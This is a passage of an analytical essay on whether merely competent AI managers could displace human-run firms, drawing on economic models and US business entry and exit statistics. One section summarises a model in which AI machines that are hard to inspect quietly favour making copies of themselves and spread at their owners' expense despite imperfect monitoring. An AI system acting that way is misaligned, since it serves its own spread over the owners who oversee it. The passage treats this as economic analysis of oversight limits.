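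Start-up costs can also decide whether firms automate. In a basic version of the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a low entry cost attracts so many firms that all of them automate. At an intermediate entry cost, the prospect of automation deters the last potential entrant, and the existing firms stay profitable without automating. When entry is expensive, too few firms enter for automation to become an issue. Expensive licences or equipment could similarly protect human managers' jobs, even where an AI manager performs well above the break-even level.

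### Firms that often fail

The discussion so far assumes that the AI manager is consistently mediocre. An AI agent might instead run a shop well for months and then ruin it with one mistake, such as spending all the cash on stock that nobody wants. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 1% a month, 55% of firms would still be open after five years, compared with 16% if it were 3%.

A high failure rate need not keep AI-run firms out of a market. In Restuccia and Rogerson's model, a firm has the same chance of closing every year, and entry continues until a new firm's expected profits equal its start-up cost. A firm with a 3% chance of failing each month lasts 33 months on average. If it costs $5,000 to start, it needs to make about $150 a month to pay that back, ignoring interest. An owner who wants a return of 1% a month on the money needs about $198. To keep 1,000 such firms open, people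 would have to start 30 every month, at a total cost of $150,000.

The same failure rate matters much more when a firm is expensive to start. A restaurant that costs $200,000 to open would need to make $6,000 a month to cover its risk of failing. AI managers that occasionally make mistakes bad enough to close the firm are therefore more likely to spread among online shops than among restaurants or factories.

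The break-even formula can include the risk of failure as an extra fixed cost. With a $5,000 start-up cost and a 3% chance of failure each month, this adds $1,800 a year to the shop's $6,000 for AI management and raises the break-even level from 71% to 74%. With a $50,000 start-up cost, it adds $18,000 a year and the break-even level is 87%. These figures ignore the human-run shop's risk of failure, and including it would lower the break-even level a little.

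They also assume that the owner bears the whole loss, but suppliers with unpaid bills may bear some of it. And they assume that firms fail independently, but firms that use the same model may fail together. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when stock prices fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. New shops might replace 30 failed ones a month without much trouble, but it would be harder to replace all 1,000 if they closed in the same week.

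### Human managers can use AI too

The human manager in these examples works without AI. If AI helps that manager get 20% more from the same workers, A_human rises by 20%, and the bar rises from 71% to 85% of the old human level. In the shop where management is only half of the fixed cost, the bar rises from 91% to 110%. The AI manager would then have to be better than the human manager was without AI, and a merely competent one would lose.

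The 20% figure is only an example, and advances in AI may improve both AI managers and human managers who use AI. If the next model makes both 20% better, the AI manager still needs the same fraction of the assisted human's performance to compete. The comparison depends on how much a person adds to what the AI system could do alone. In the original shop, a human who costs ten times as much as the AI system has to get 41% more from the same workers to justify the expense. If the workforce has to stay at 8.5, 16% more is enough.

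AI may also let one person manage more people. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models a manager who spends some time on each worker. In the model, AI can handle the routine part of that work, but the rest requires human judgement, which limits team size. If each worker still needs 5% of a manager's time, one manager can handle at most 20 workers. A human-run chain could use AI in this way to spread one manager's pay over several shops and compete with AI-run shops on cost.

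Larger firms have a hierarchy of managers and can replace only some of them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) finds that middle managers are the most exposed only if the savings and the difficulty of replacing people vary between levels in a particular way. Partial replacement lowers F_human. If a human-run firm halves its management costs without performing worse, the threshold for a rival with a $6,000 AI manager to compete on cost rises from 71% to 79%.

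### Cheap copies compete with each other

Another objection is that AI management isn't worth much to a firm's owner because it is so easy to copy. The first shop with an AI manager that is 80% as good as a human could sell lamps for $10 that cost it $8.85. But anyone else can rent the same manager, and competition between identical shops then pushes the price down to $8.85. Imas and colleagues likewise argue that skills in general no longer earn extra pay for being scarce once AI can copy them.

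This objection is right about profits, but human-run firms face the lower price whether or not anyone makes much profit from it. With hardly any profit to reinvest, existing AI-run firms would grow slowly, so AI management would have to spread mostly through new firms.

Lower prices may also reduce people's pay without causing them to leave. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, AI agents match the average person and bring the price down to their unit cost. Pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 for specialists and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators, but all fourteen people keep working because they could earn only 0.25 elsewhere. The example in which human-run firms suddenly disappear assumes that people could earn four times as much elsewhere.

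The company that supplies the AI system might keep the savings for itself. Without competitors, it could raise the price of the manager that is 80% as good from $6,000 to about $13,600 a year before AI-run shops lost their cost advantage. Lamps would then still cost about $10, and human-run shops would be under little pressure. This is less likely with several suppliers. Sharp and colleagues expect the most capable systems to remain expensive but think that a cheaper, "good-enough" tier may suffice for most basic uses. Competition between suppliers could therefore keep the price of merely competent management low.

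### When the cheaper firm does not win

The formula treats the two firms' products as identical. If customers will pay 20% more for the human-run firm's version, the standard the AI manager must meet rises by a fifth, from 71% to 85%. A premium of 41% cancels the whole advantage of cutting the fixed cost to a tenth. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such premium for computer games designed by people, but customers may pay more for a well-known brand regardless of who manages the firm.

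A firm's survival depends only partly on low costs. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* uses data on real producers in industries where prices and quantities are recorded separately, so it can distinguish efficient producers from those that can charge more. It finds that efficiency and demand each have their own effect on survival. Young producers also charge lower prices than incumbents, so an AI-run entrant may need costs well below those of its rivals while it builds up a customer base.

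In some markets, no realistic cost advantage is enough to compete. A patent can keep a cheaper producer out. And sellers have little reason to join an online marketplace that has no buyers, even if its AI manager costs nothing and it charges no fees.

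## Models of markets where AI-run and human-run firms compete

The break-even formula compares one AI-run firm with one human-run firm and assumes wages stay the same. In a real market, people may accept lower pay to keep their jobs, firms can mix people with AI, and the price of AI may rise as more firms want it. Several recent models include some of these responses, and they reach different results about which firms survive.

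### Teams of specialists against copies of one AI

In the main example of Imas and colleagues, 14 people are available to work: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Firms can also run any number of identical copies of an AI agent, at a computing cost of 1 per copy. A firm can sell in a large market, where buyers will take any amount at the going price, or in a small niche. Nobody in the example owns or directs a firm, and the coordinators are the closest it has to managers.

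A firm with *m* members, whether people or AI copies, produces

*L* · e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) · (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

per member. *L* is the firm's competence, the harmonic mean of its average skills, and *c* is its members' average coordination score. The middle term rises as members divide up the work, then levels off. The last term falls as the firm grows if *c* is below 1, because members spend more of their time keeping each other informed. Output per member is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 members. For coders and writers, who score 0.75 on coordination, that is six. At a score of 0.95 it would be 34. Higher competence raises output by the same proportion at every size and so leaves the best size unchanged.

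A coder working alone produces 3.6 units. Six coders together produce 5.0 each, and three coders with three writers produce 13.8 each, because each group covers the other's weakness. Copies of one AI can't cover for each other, since they all have the same weaknesses. An AI that scores 3 at both coding and writing would beat all 14 people in individual tests, but with average human coordination an all-AI firm would produce only 8.8 units per copy.

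Minimal AGI scores only 1.69 at both tasks and 0.78 at coordination, so an all-AI firm produces 4.9 units per copy. That still lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to 0.20 and specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90, though all 14 people keep their jobs. About seven of the twelve specialists work in firms made up almost entirely of AI, where one specialist is worth 2.9 copies. The other five form a human-only firm with the two coordinators. Employment could therefore stay high while AI-heavy firms took over most of the market.

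### How cheap the AI has to be

People keep their jobs in this example partly because AI is expensive. A copy of the AI costs 1, whereas a person will work for anything above 0.25. The argument about merely competent AI assumes that AI costs much less than a person.

The same formula gives the price at which all-AI firms would undercut the teams of specialists. All-AI firms have lower costs when the price of a copy divided by its output is less than the outside wage (the lowest pay a person will accept) divided by the 13.8 units that each team member produces.

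| AI's skill at both tasks | AI's coordination | Output per copy | All-AI firms are cheaper if a copy costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 0.78 | 4.9 | 36% of the outside wage |
| 1.69 | 0.95 | 7.7 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 12.2 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 13.8 | 100% |

These percentages follow from the formula but do not appear in the paper. They suggest that an AI no better than the average person could still drive out teams of excellent specialists if it cost about a third of what those specialists could earn elsewhere. If it cost slightly less, about 34%, even a mostly-AI firm would no longer gain by hiring one of them. An AI like the lamp shop's manager, which costs a tenth as much as a person, would easily be cheap enough.

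### Gradual and sudden replacement

Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1 for their two transition paths, so that a copy of the AI costs as much as the lowest pay a person will accept. The AI then has no price advantage and must win on output.

On the gradual path, AI coordination stays at 0.96 and one firm with both people and AI serves the niche. It employs 4.6 specialists when the AI's skill is 3, 2.4 when it is 3.15, and none when it reaches 3.3. (The model treats people as divisible.) Specialists raise the firm's competence but lower its average coordination, and as the AI's skill improves, the gain in competence stops making up for the loss in coordination. The niche's small size protects the specialists for a while, because an all-AI firm of the best size would have about 43 copies and produce four times as much as the niche buys. By the time this path starts, human-only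 firms have already disappeared from the niche and the large market is all AI.

On the sudden path, the AI's skill stays at 4, which makes it less than half as good at coding as a coder, and an all-AI firm has a competence of 4 against a human team's 5. But as AI coordination rises from 0.80, the best size for an all-AI firm grows, and the larger size makes up for its members' lower skill. When coordination reaches 0.852, a firm of about 11 copies produces as much per member as a human team of six. Just above that point, the human teams can no longer match the price and still pay 1, so all twelve specialists leave. All twelve have jobs until then, so employment figures would give no warning, but their pay would, because it falls from 1.14 to 1 beforehand.

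This path supports the "merely competent" claim, because when the human teams disappear, the AI is still worse than the specialists at their work and the coordinators at theirs. But it is better than an average worker, and its competence of 4 is more than twice that of any of the 14 people working alone. At these prices, an AI that scored below about 2.4 at both tasks could not undercut the human teams, however close its coordination came to 1.

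The suddenness depends on every specialist having the same outside wage. If some would stay for 0.25 and others only for 1, they would leave one after another as pay fell. If all would stay for 0.25, human teams could cut pay and survive until each AI copy produced about 55 units, four times the original threshold.

The cost of computing also stays at 1 however many copies of the AI firms run. If demand pushed that cost up by 10%, the AI would need a coordination score of about 0.89 to undercut the human teams. Incumbents have no advantages, since a new firm pays no start-up cost and does not have to win over loyal customers. It can even propose to reorganise the whole industry, and it succeeds if workers and consumers end up no worse off.

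The model compares markets that have fully adjusted to each level of AI ability, so "sudden" means that the human firms all disappear at one level of ability. The change could still take decades if customers switched slowly.

Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly depends on how well the two work in the same firm. If mixed firms do better than all-human or all-AI ones, they shed people gradually. If people and AI do worse together than apart, the market splits into all-human and all-AI firms, and one kind can undercut the other. An industry can move from the first case to the second as AI coordination improves, so jobs might disappear slowly at first and then abruptly. Current AI agents are probably well short of that point, since one estimate that Imas and colleagues cite puts their coordination between 0.48 and 0.68.

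### AI as the manager who handles exceptions

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) gives management a clearer role. In its model, people differ in knowledge, which is the share of problems they can solve. Workers try each problem first and take the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver", a manager who deals only with these exceptions and spends a fixed amount of time on each. If an exception takes the solver half as long as a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half their problems.

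In one model, AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and each can be a worker, be a solver who answers workers' questions, or work alone. The effect on firms depends on whose job the AI could have done before. A basic AI, with about as much knowledge as a human worker, takes over routine work, and the best human solvers move to supervising it. The remaining human workers still need someone to ask, so some of the more knowledgeable ones become solvers. An advanced AI, with as much knowledge as a human solver, answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest human solvers go back to routine work.

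In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) show that a basic AI makes both the smallest and the largest firms smaller, measured by output, while an advanced AI makes both larger. In their example, 100 million people form 23.6 million firms before AI. The number of firms rises to 46.7 million with an AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, and to 29.3 million with one that can solve 85%.

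In this model, only human managers who know more than the AI keep their role, so an AI manager is the least knowledgeable manager in the economy. The best human managers gain because they can supervise AI workers who rarely need help. One human manager can support about 13 AI workers that solve 85% of their problems themselves. If the AI is good enough, the largest firms consist of a single person in charge of AI workers. A merely competent AI would therefore take over the lower end of management, while the best human managers would run bigger firms than before.

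But in this model, an AI manager has no cost advantage over an equally good human one. The total amount of computing power is fixed, and there is more of it than people can work with, so some AI agents always work alone. Firms therefore bid up the price of an agent until it equals what the agent produces by itself. A person with the same knowledge earns the same amount, which is less than they earned before AI arrived.

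This result depends on there always being more work to do. In an extension of the model, computing power is so plentiful that production opportunities run out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in problems it can't solve.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, whether for technical reasons or because of regulation. Some computing power then sits idle, so AI advice is free. The least knowledgeable people gain more than they would from AI that can work by itself, but total output is lower. Firms in a country that required people to stay in charge of production would therefore produce less than firms in a country without such a rule.

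The model's main weakness is that it has no large all-AI firms. Firms have at most two layers, and an AI solver has exactly the same knowledge as an AI worker, so no firm gains from using AI in both layers. In practice, a second copy of the same AI system may catch mistakes or work on a different part of a problem. The model also has no fixed costs, which removes the advantage a cheap manager gives a small firm.

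### Machines that favour themselves

Both models assume that owners know what they are getting. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) examine what happens when they don't. A firm buys a machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The software then divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines, which run copies of the same software. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, enough to replace itself, and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy.

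If buyers can read the machines' software, the market can keep machines that make more copies from spreading. The price of these machines falls to zero, so an owner has no reason to supply electricity for making more of them. If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. The ones that make more copies then take over, and eventually machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume, even though owners can unplug any machine at any time.

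In the more realistic, intermediate case, buyers see an imprecise measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measure is never off by more than 0.1 copies, and the chance of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches that limit. A machine that makes 1.1 copies is detected half the time. If buyers scrap its copies whenever that happens, an average of 0.55 survive, and the type dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only once in 200 times, so an average of 1.005 survive and the type spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfect measure, however accurate, the only stable outcome is the one with no consumption.

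Competition could therefore spread an AI among firms at its owners' expense if the AI were just hard to inspect and slightly wasteful, even if it were neither superhuman nor deceptive. The process could be very slow, though. In the numerical example, the wasteful type would need about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to half of all machines.

The proof depends on small deviations being almost undetectable. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time. If buyers scrapped the copies they caught, an average of only 0.96 per machine would survive, and the line would die out. The model also assumes that machines pass on their own software and that people can't change it. A shop's AI agent does not reproduce in this way. Its developer keeps the original, so the owner can remove any accumulated errors by reinstalling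 it. The danger is more realistic where AI systems help to train their successors or choose which AI services a firm buys.

### Markets where AI chooses every strategy

An AI manager can also serve its owner badly without favouring itself. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that each let an AI agent choose their business model from a catalogue that may contain billions of options. The agent predicts how each option would perform, picks one and learns from the results, but it sees results only for the option it picked.

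For example, a shop's agent might expect an 8% return from selling lamps and 5% from renting them out. It sells them and earns the 8% it predicted, so it never learns that renting would have earned 12%. The paper proves that markets settle into this state, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, even if there are surprises along the way. Each agent then predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and does the best it can given its beliefs, some of which are wrong.

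Profits can stay high because each firm may have found a distinct position that its rivals have little reason to imitate. That goes against the prediction that AI-run firms will compete prices down to cost. A human-run firm could also enter the market with a business model that no agent has tried.

The paper assumes but does not show that people can think of business models outside the agents' catalogues. People may be no better than the agents at looking for them. The paper cites earlier research in which human managers, who also learned only from what they had tried, invested too little in improving their processes. Every firm in the model delegates strategy to AI, so the model gives no direct evidence of how AI-run firms would do against human-run ones.

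### One giant firm or many small ones

Imas and colleagues find a tipping point for firm size at a coordination score of 1. Below 1, firms have a best size, so a growing market gains more firms and even the largest firm's share shrinks towards zero. Above 1, a larger firm always has lower unit costs. At a score of 1.25, a very large firm could double its output by spending only about 74% more. A single all-AI firm then ends up with almost all of a large market, even if its AI copies are no better at individual tasks than the average person.

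People do better in small markets, where a giant firm can't use its size. In one example, the AI is better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination. All twelve specialists still have jobs in the small market, but they earn 0.27, barely above the outside wage of 0.25.

Hadfield and Koh's reasons for expecting giant AI-run firms, such as agents that share every improvement, are in effect reasons to think AI coordination could exceed 1. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives another reason to expect central control. Local managers have traditionally made many decisions because they knew things head office did not. AI can put some of that knowledge into a form others can use and can process far more of it, which makes it more efficient to decide centrally.

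AI could also push the other way. Firms exist partly because finding suppliers and agreeing contracts with them is costly. Imas and colleagues contrast their model with the work of Shahidi and co-authors (2025), who ask whether AI agents could eliminate those costs. If they did, a small firm could buy most of what a large one does for itself. Shahidi and co-authors also expect people to use agents that decide about as well as they would themselves, or somewhat worse, when the agents cost less. This applies the "merely competent" argument to customers. If buyers' agents compared every seller on price, human-run shops would lose some of the protection they now get from customers' habits and loyalty.

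### Where the models agree and where they conflict

In the models by Imas and colleagues and by Ide and Talamàs, AI can change who runs what without surpassing the best people. It lowers the pay of the people it can most easily replace, often before any of them lose their jobs. Falling pay for average managers would therefore be an earlier sign of a handover to AI than a fall in their number.

The models differ mainly in the price of AI. In Ide and Talamàs's model, computing power is in fixed supply, so a merely competent AI costs as much as a merely competent person and has no advantage. In Imas and colleagues' model, firms can always get another copy of an AI at the same cost, and if that cost is low enough, average AI can drive out excellent teams. Fixed supply is the more realistic assumption while demand for computing grows faster than suppliers can build data centres, and constant cost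 is more realistic once they have caught up. A shortage of computing power could therefore delay a handover to AI managers even if they were already good enough.

The models also disagree about who would run the largest firms. Ide and Talamàs put a highly knowledgeable person at the top, while Imas and colleagues allow firms with no people. The difference comes from what AI agents can do for each other. If a team of copies achieves little more than the same copies working separately, large firms will still need people to handle what the copies can't.

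None of these models includes the cost of opening a shop, the years it takes to build up customers or the reluctance of owners to close. They describe where a market would end up, but the time it would take to get there depends on how quickly real firms open, grow and fail.

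## Business records: how much of the economy turns over through entry and exit

New firms replace old ones quickly, but employment shifts to them slowly. In the United States, new firms make up about 9% of firms with employees each year but employ only about 2% of private-sector workers. If AI systems took charge only of new firms, they could therefore be running many small businesses within ten years while most people still worked for firms run by humans.

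### Entry, exit and survival

*Business Dynamics and Investment*, from the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES), lists 508,777 new American firms in 2023, the latest year available, below the 2006 peak of 541,317. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023, up from 5.53 million in 2022. Since the total rose by about 50,000, roughly 460,000 firms, or about 8%, must have disappeared. This estimate includes mergers, which the Census Bureau does not count as exits.

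Newman and Fikri put the rate of entry at 8.9% in 2021, the highest since the recession of 2007–09. In the European Union, new firms also make up roughly a tenth of all firms each year, although the figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, includes firms without employees.

About half of new US businesses close within five years. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) gives average survival rates for 1994 to 2022: 67.7% of new workplaces with employees lasted two years, 49.2% lasted five and 33.9% lasted ten. The risk of closing falls with age: 69.5% of those that reached five years also reached ten. The pandemic did not change this much. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6% of US companies founded in March 2019 were still operating in March 2024.

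These survival rates are for establishments, which are usually single places of work, such as a shop or a factory. One firm can own many. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), 1.3 million new establishments opened in the year to March 2026, with 3.9 million jobs, about 2.9% of private-sector employment. In the year to June 2025, the latest for which the Bureau has data on permanent closures, 1.2 million establishments closed permanently, with the loss of 3.6 million jobs, or 2.7%.

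By 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million more U.S. establishments than the Census Bureau did. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *New U.S. Business Establishments*, trace the gap mainly to employers the Census Bureau leaves out, who provide services to elderly and disabled people, and to firms that have more establishments in one set of records than in the other. A rise in the number of establishments is therefore weak evidence of a wave of new firms.

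### Turnover is concentrated in small firms

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes job gains and losses by size of firm. The yearly rates below come from adding up the four quarters to March 2026.

| Employees in the firm | Jobs at opening firms, as a share of jobs in firms of that size | Jobs at closing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| 50–249 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 250 or more | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
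| All | 3.0% | 2.9% |

These rates overstate permanent turnover because they include businesses that shut for the winter and reopen. Truly new establishments account for only about 62% of the jobs at establishment openings. If the share is the same for firms, new firms bring in about 2% of all jobs each year, and about 7% of jobs at firms with fewer than 50 employees.

The rates for large firms are also a little too low. When a firm with 1,000 employees closes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) assigns its last 249 jobs to the smaller size classes. But this effect is far too small to explain the difference between small and large firms. Large firms rarely close within a single quarter, and more often they shrink or another firm buys them.

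New owners replace old ones fastest among small firms, where the cost argument for AI management is also strongest. Firms with 250 or more employees have more than half of private-sector jobs, and entry and exit affect almost none of those jobs. AI could come to manage those jobs only if the firms delegated to it, or if AI-run rivals grew large enough to take their customers.

Many more jobs are gained and lost when existing businesses grow or shrink than when businesses open or close. In the first quarter of 2026, expanding establishments added 5.9 million jobs and contracting ones cut 5.8 million, while openings added and closures cut about 1.5 million each. An AI-run firm that survives its first years could therefore spread AI management more by expanding than it did by opening. How much it expands depends on whether better firms grow faster.

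### How economists divide up productivity growth

Economists study the effect of entry and exit by splitting an industry's productivity growth into its sources. The industry's productivity, *P*, is the average of its firms' productivities, *p*, weighted by each firm's share of the industry, *s*. The average can rise because firms improve, because better firms gain share, or because good firms enter and bad ones exit.

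Suppose a town has three shops. Shop A has half the workers and sells $100,000 of goods per worker, shop B has 30% and sells $120,000, and shop C has 20% and sells $70,000. Average sales per worker are $100,000. Over the next few years, A's sales per worker rise to $104,000 and B's share of the workers rises to 35%. C closes, and a new shop, D, opens with 15% of the workers and sales of $130,000 per worker. The average is now $113,500.

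| Part | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Within firms | Old share × change in productivity | 0.50 × $4,000 = $2,000 |
| Between firms | Change in share × (old productivity − old average) | 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Entry | New firm's share × (its productivity − old average) | 0.15 × $30,000 = $4,500 |
| Exit | Closed firm's share × (old average − its productivity) | 0.20 × $30,000 = $6,000 |

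A fifth part, the change in share times the change in productivity, captures firms that both improve and grow. It is zero here because A did not grow and B did not improve. Entry and exit account for $10,500 of the $13,500 increase, or 78%.

Applied to real data, the method can measure how much market selection contributes to growth. If most growth comes from within firms, incumbents adapt and keep their customers, which would favour a handover to AI management inside existing firms. If most comes from entry and exit, incumbents that fail to adapt tend to lose their place to newcomers, which would favour a handover through AI-managed firms replacing them.

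### Retail and the wider economy

American retail in the 1990s fits the second pattern. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) applied this kind of calculation to census records of individual stores and found that nearly all the growth in output per worker came from productive new stores replacing much less productive ones.

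That seems to support the argument about AI-run shops, since online shops are retailers, but many of the productive new stores belonged to large national chains, while many of the stores that closed were their owner's only one. When a chain opens a branch and a local shop closes, data on stores show an entry and an exit, but data on firms show the new branch as growth of an existing firm. Schumpeter expected something similar of chain stores. The retail record therefore shows that new shops can displace old ones on a large scale, but much of the displacement was by firms that already had money, suppliers and a brand. If AI-run shops spread in the same way, existing chains might own many of them.

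*How Destructive Is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) reaches a very different result for the whole American private economy outside farming. It concludes that most productivity growth from 1983 to 2013 came from incumbents. Firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction, in which a firm takes over a product from a competitor.

They infer these improvements from employment records, using a model in which each source of growth produces its own pattern of employment, and look for the mix of sources that fits the records. Firms less than five years old have only a modest share of jobs, so in the model they cannot be responsible for most growth. A firm that loses a product to a rival should also lose many jobs at once. Such large losses, and the equally large gains at rival firms, are less common than they would be if creative destruction were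 the main source of growth.

The method's weak point is that it measures success by jobs. An entrant that took many customers with few workers would look unimportant, and an AI-run firm might be that kind of entrant.

*Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) tests selection more directly, using manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Learning within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts between them. A firm's productivity relative to its rivals explained little of how fast it grew. Firms whose own productivity was rising grew faster, but even that explained only a small part of the differences in growth.

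The results of Dosi and colleagues make a fast handover between firms seem less likely. They suggest that a steady cost advantage may produce only a small *g*, the growth advantage in the replicator equation. An AI-run factory with costs 10% lower than its rivals' might earn more but stay the same size.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of industry. A customer can try a new supermarket on the way home, whereas a manufacturer has to test a new supplier's brake parts before using them. Selection should therefore work faster in retail than in most manufacturing.

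The studies also track different units. Foster and colleagues follow stores, while Garcia-Macia and colleagues follow firms, so a new branch of a national chain is an entrant in the first study and part of an incumbent in the second.

Entry also looks more important when it is measured over longer periods. Over ten years, a shop that opened in the second year and then improved for eight years counts entirely as entry. Year-by-year data would count only its first year as entry and the rest as improvement within a firm.

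The retail study is the closest match for AI-run online shops, but it gives limited support to the idea that independent newcomers would take over. For manufacturing, and for large firms generally, the evidence points to change inside existing firms.

### Turnover has slowed since the 1970s

The American economy has become less dynamic over the past few decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* (2024), new establishments made up 15.1% of the total in 1978 and 11.6% in 2022. Jobs at new establishments fell from 6.8% of employment to 4.5%. The exit rate stayed fairly level. The number of new firms rose by about 7% over the period, but the number of existing firms grew faster.

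In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues tested two explanations for why workers move between firms less than they used to. Firms' fortunes might vary less, or firms might respond less when their fortunes change. The data supported the second. Differences in productivity between firms had grown, but a firm that became more productive hired fewer extra workers than a similar firm would have in earlier decades.

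If that is still true, AI-run firms with lower costs would displace their rivals more slowly than low-cost newcomers did in the 1980s. But the finding may not fully apply to AI-run firms, because some of the slowdown could come from the cost of hiring and training people, and a firm that grows by renting more computing power avoids much of that cost.

The pandemic interrupted the decline. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023) saw modest signs of a reversal but thought it too early to say the decline had ended.

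### How far entry alone could take a handover

The official rates allow a rough estimate of how fast AI-run firms could spread if every existing firm kept its human manager. Suppose a fraction *d* of firms close each year and new firms replace them. After *t* years, (1 − *d*)^*t* of the original firms are left. If a fraction *q* of the new firms are AI-run, the AI-run share of all firms is

*q*(1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*)

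The same formula works for jobs if *d* is the share of jobs that passes to new firms each year. The table assumes that half of all new firms are AI-run from the first year, which is far above any plausible figure for 2026.

| What is counted | Yearly replacement (*d*) | AI-run share after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with employees | 9% | 31% | 42% |
| Jobs at firms with fewer than 50 employees | 6.7% | 25% | 38% |
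| Jobs at all new establishments, including branches of existing firms | 2.9% | 13% | 22% |
| Jobs at all firms | 2% | 9% | 17% |

Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, AI-run firms would have under 3% of the jobs after ten years, even if seasonal reopenings count as entry.

Under this formula, the AI-run share cannot exceed *q*. If 80% of new firms were AI-run, it would take about ten years for AI to run half of all firms, but about 49 years for AI-run firms to have half of all jobs.

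The formula assumes that every firm is equally likely to close, but new firms close much more often than old ones. Many new firms therefore replace other new firms, and established firms last longer. With the official survival rates instead of a constant *d*, the ten-year share of firms falls from 31% to about 26%. It would fall further if AI managers often made mistakes that put their firms out of business. If AI-run firms closed at a rate of 3% a month and the number of new firms stayed the same, after ten years there would be about 14% as many AI-run firms as there are firms today.

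Closures also come in waves. The survival rate of mining, oil and gas businesses born in 2013 fell by 15.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2016, after oil prices collapsed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). A similar shock could close many human-run firms in one industry and make room for AI-run entrants within a year or two, instead of the decade it would take at the steady rate.

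Cheaper management should also raise the rate of entry. If the replacement rate doubled to 18% a year, AI-run firms would make up 43% of all firms after ten years instead of 31%. The job estimates also leave out everything that happens after a firm opens. Some new firms grow very large, so a few successful AI-run chains could matter more than 100,000 small shops.

So entry alone could plausibly put AI in charge of a large minority of small firms within ten years, but not most of the economy. For AI to take over most jobs in that time, AI-run firms would have to grow very fast or existing firms would have to switch to AI management.

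### Is AI already changing entry?

Americans are applying to start businesses in record numbers. Applications rose from 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Finder's *New business statistics* (2026), which uses Census Bureau data, gives 5.62 million for 2025 and 4.72 million so far in 2026, 15.5% more than in the same period of 2025. Axios (2026) reported in May that AI was adding to the increase by giving the smallest start-ups new capabilities.

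The timing only partly fits AI as a cause. Most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and applications were only about 4% higher in 2025 than in 2021. AI is a more plausible cause of the jump in 2026, because AI agents that can handle a shop's routine work became widely available around then. But an application is only a request for a tax number. The Census Bureau (2026) projects that the applications filed in June 2026 will produce 29,741 new employers within a year, or roughly one for every twenty applications. Its counts of businesses that actually formed run only through the end of 2023.

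New workplaces with employees show no such jump. The quarterly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics add up as follows.

| Year | New establishments | Jobs in them | Jobs per new establishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.95 million | 3.4 million | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 1.04 million | 3.4 million | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 1.40 million | 4.0 million | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | 4.0 million | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 1.31 million | 3.9 million | 3.0 |

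If AI were letting founders do without staff, new establishments should be getting smaller. They shrank between 2016 and 2021 but have not shrunk since, even though AI has improved enormously. In the first quarter of 2026, 323,000 establishments opened, down from 329,000 a year earlier. Businesses that applied during 2026 may not have hired anyone yet, so a recent effect may not show up in these figures.

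About 1.2 million establishments closed permanently in 2024, up from 0.9 million in 2019. But entry had jumped in 2021, and young businesses fail most often, so closures would probably have risen even without AI.

These figures leave out firms with no employees, where an effect of AI might also appear. The SBA Office of Advocacy counted 29.8 million of them in 2022, 82% of all small businesses. Their number had nearly doubled since 1997, so the growth began long before useful AI agents existed. The count also ends just as ChatGPT appeared.

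The most direct evidence that AI affects firm entry comes from China. *AI as "Co-founder"* compares small areas before and after ChatGPT's release, using firm registrations up to the end of 2024. Areas with more AI expertise saw a sharp rise in new firms, equal to about 6% of all new firms nationwide. The whole increase came from small firms, and fewer large firms entered. The new firms also had less capital and smaller founding teams. This fits the claim that AI makes it cheaper to start a firm. It doesn't show whether AI manages any of those firms, and areas with more AI expertise may have been growing for other reasons, such as government support for the industry.

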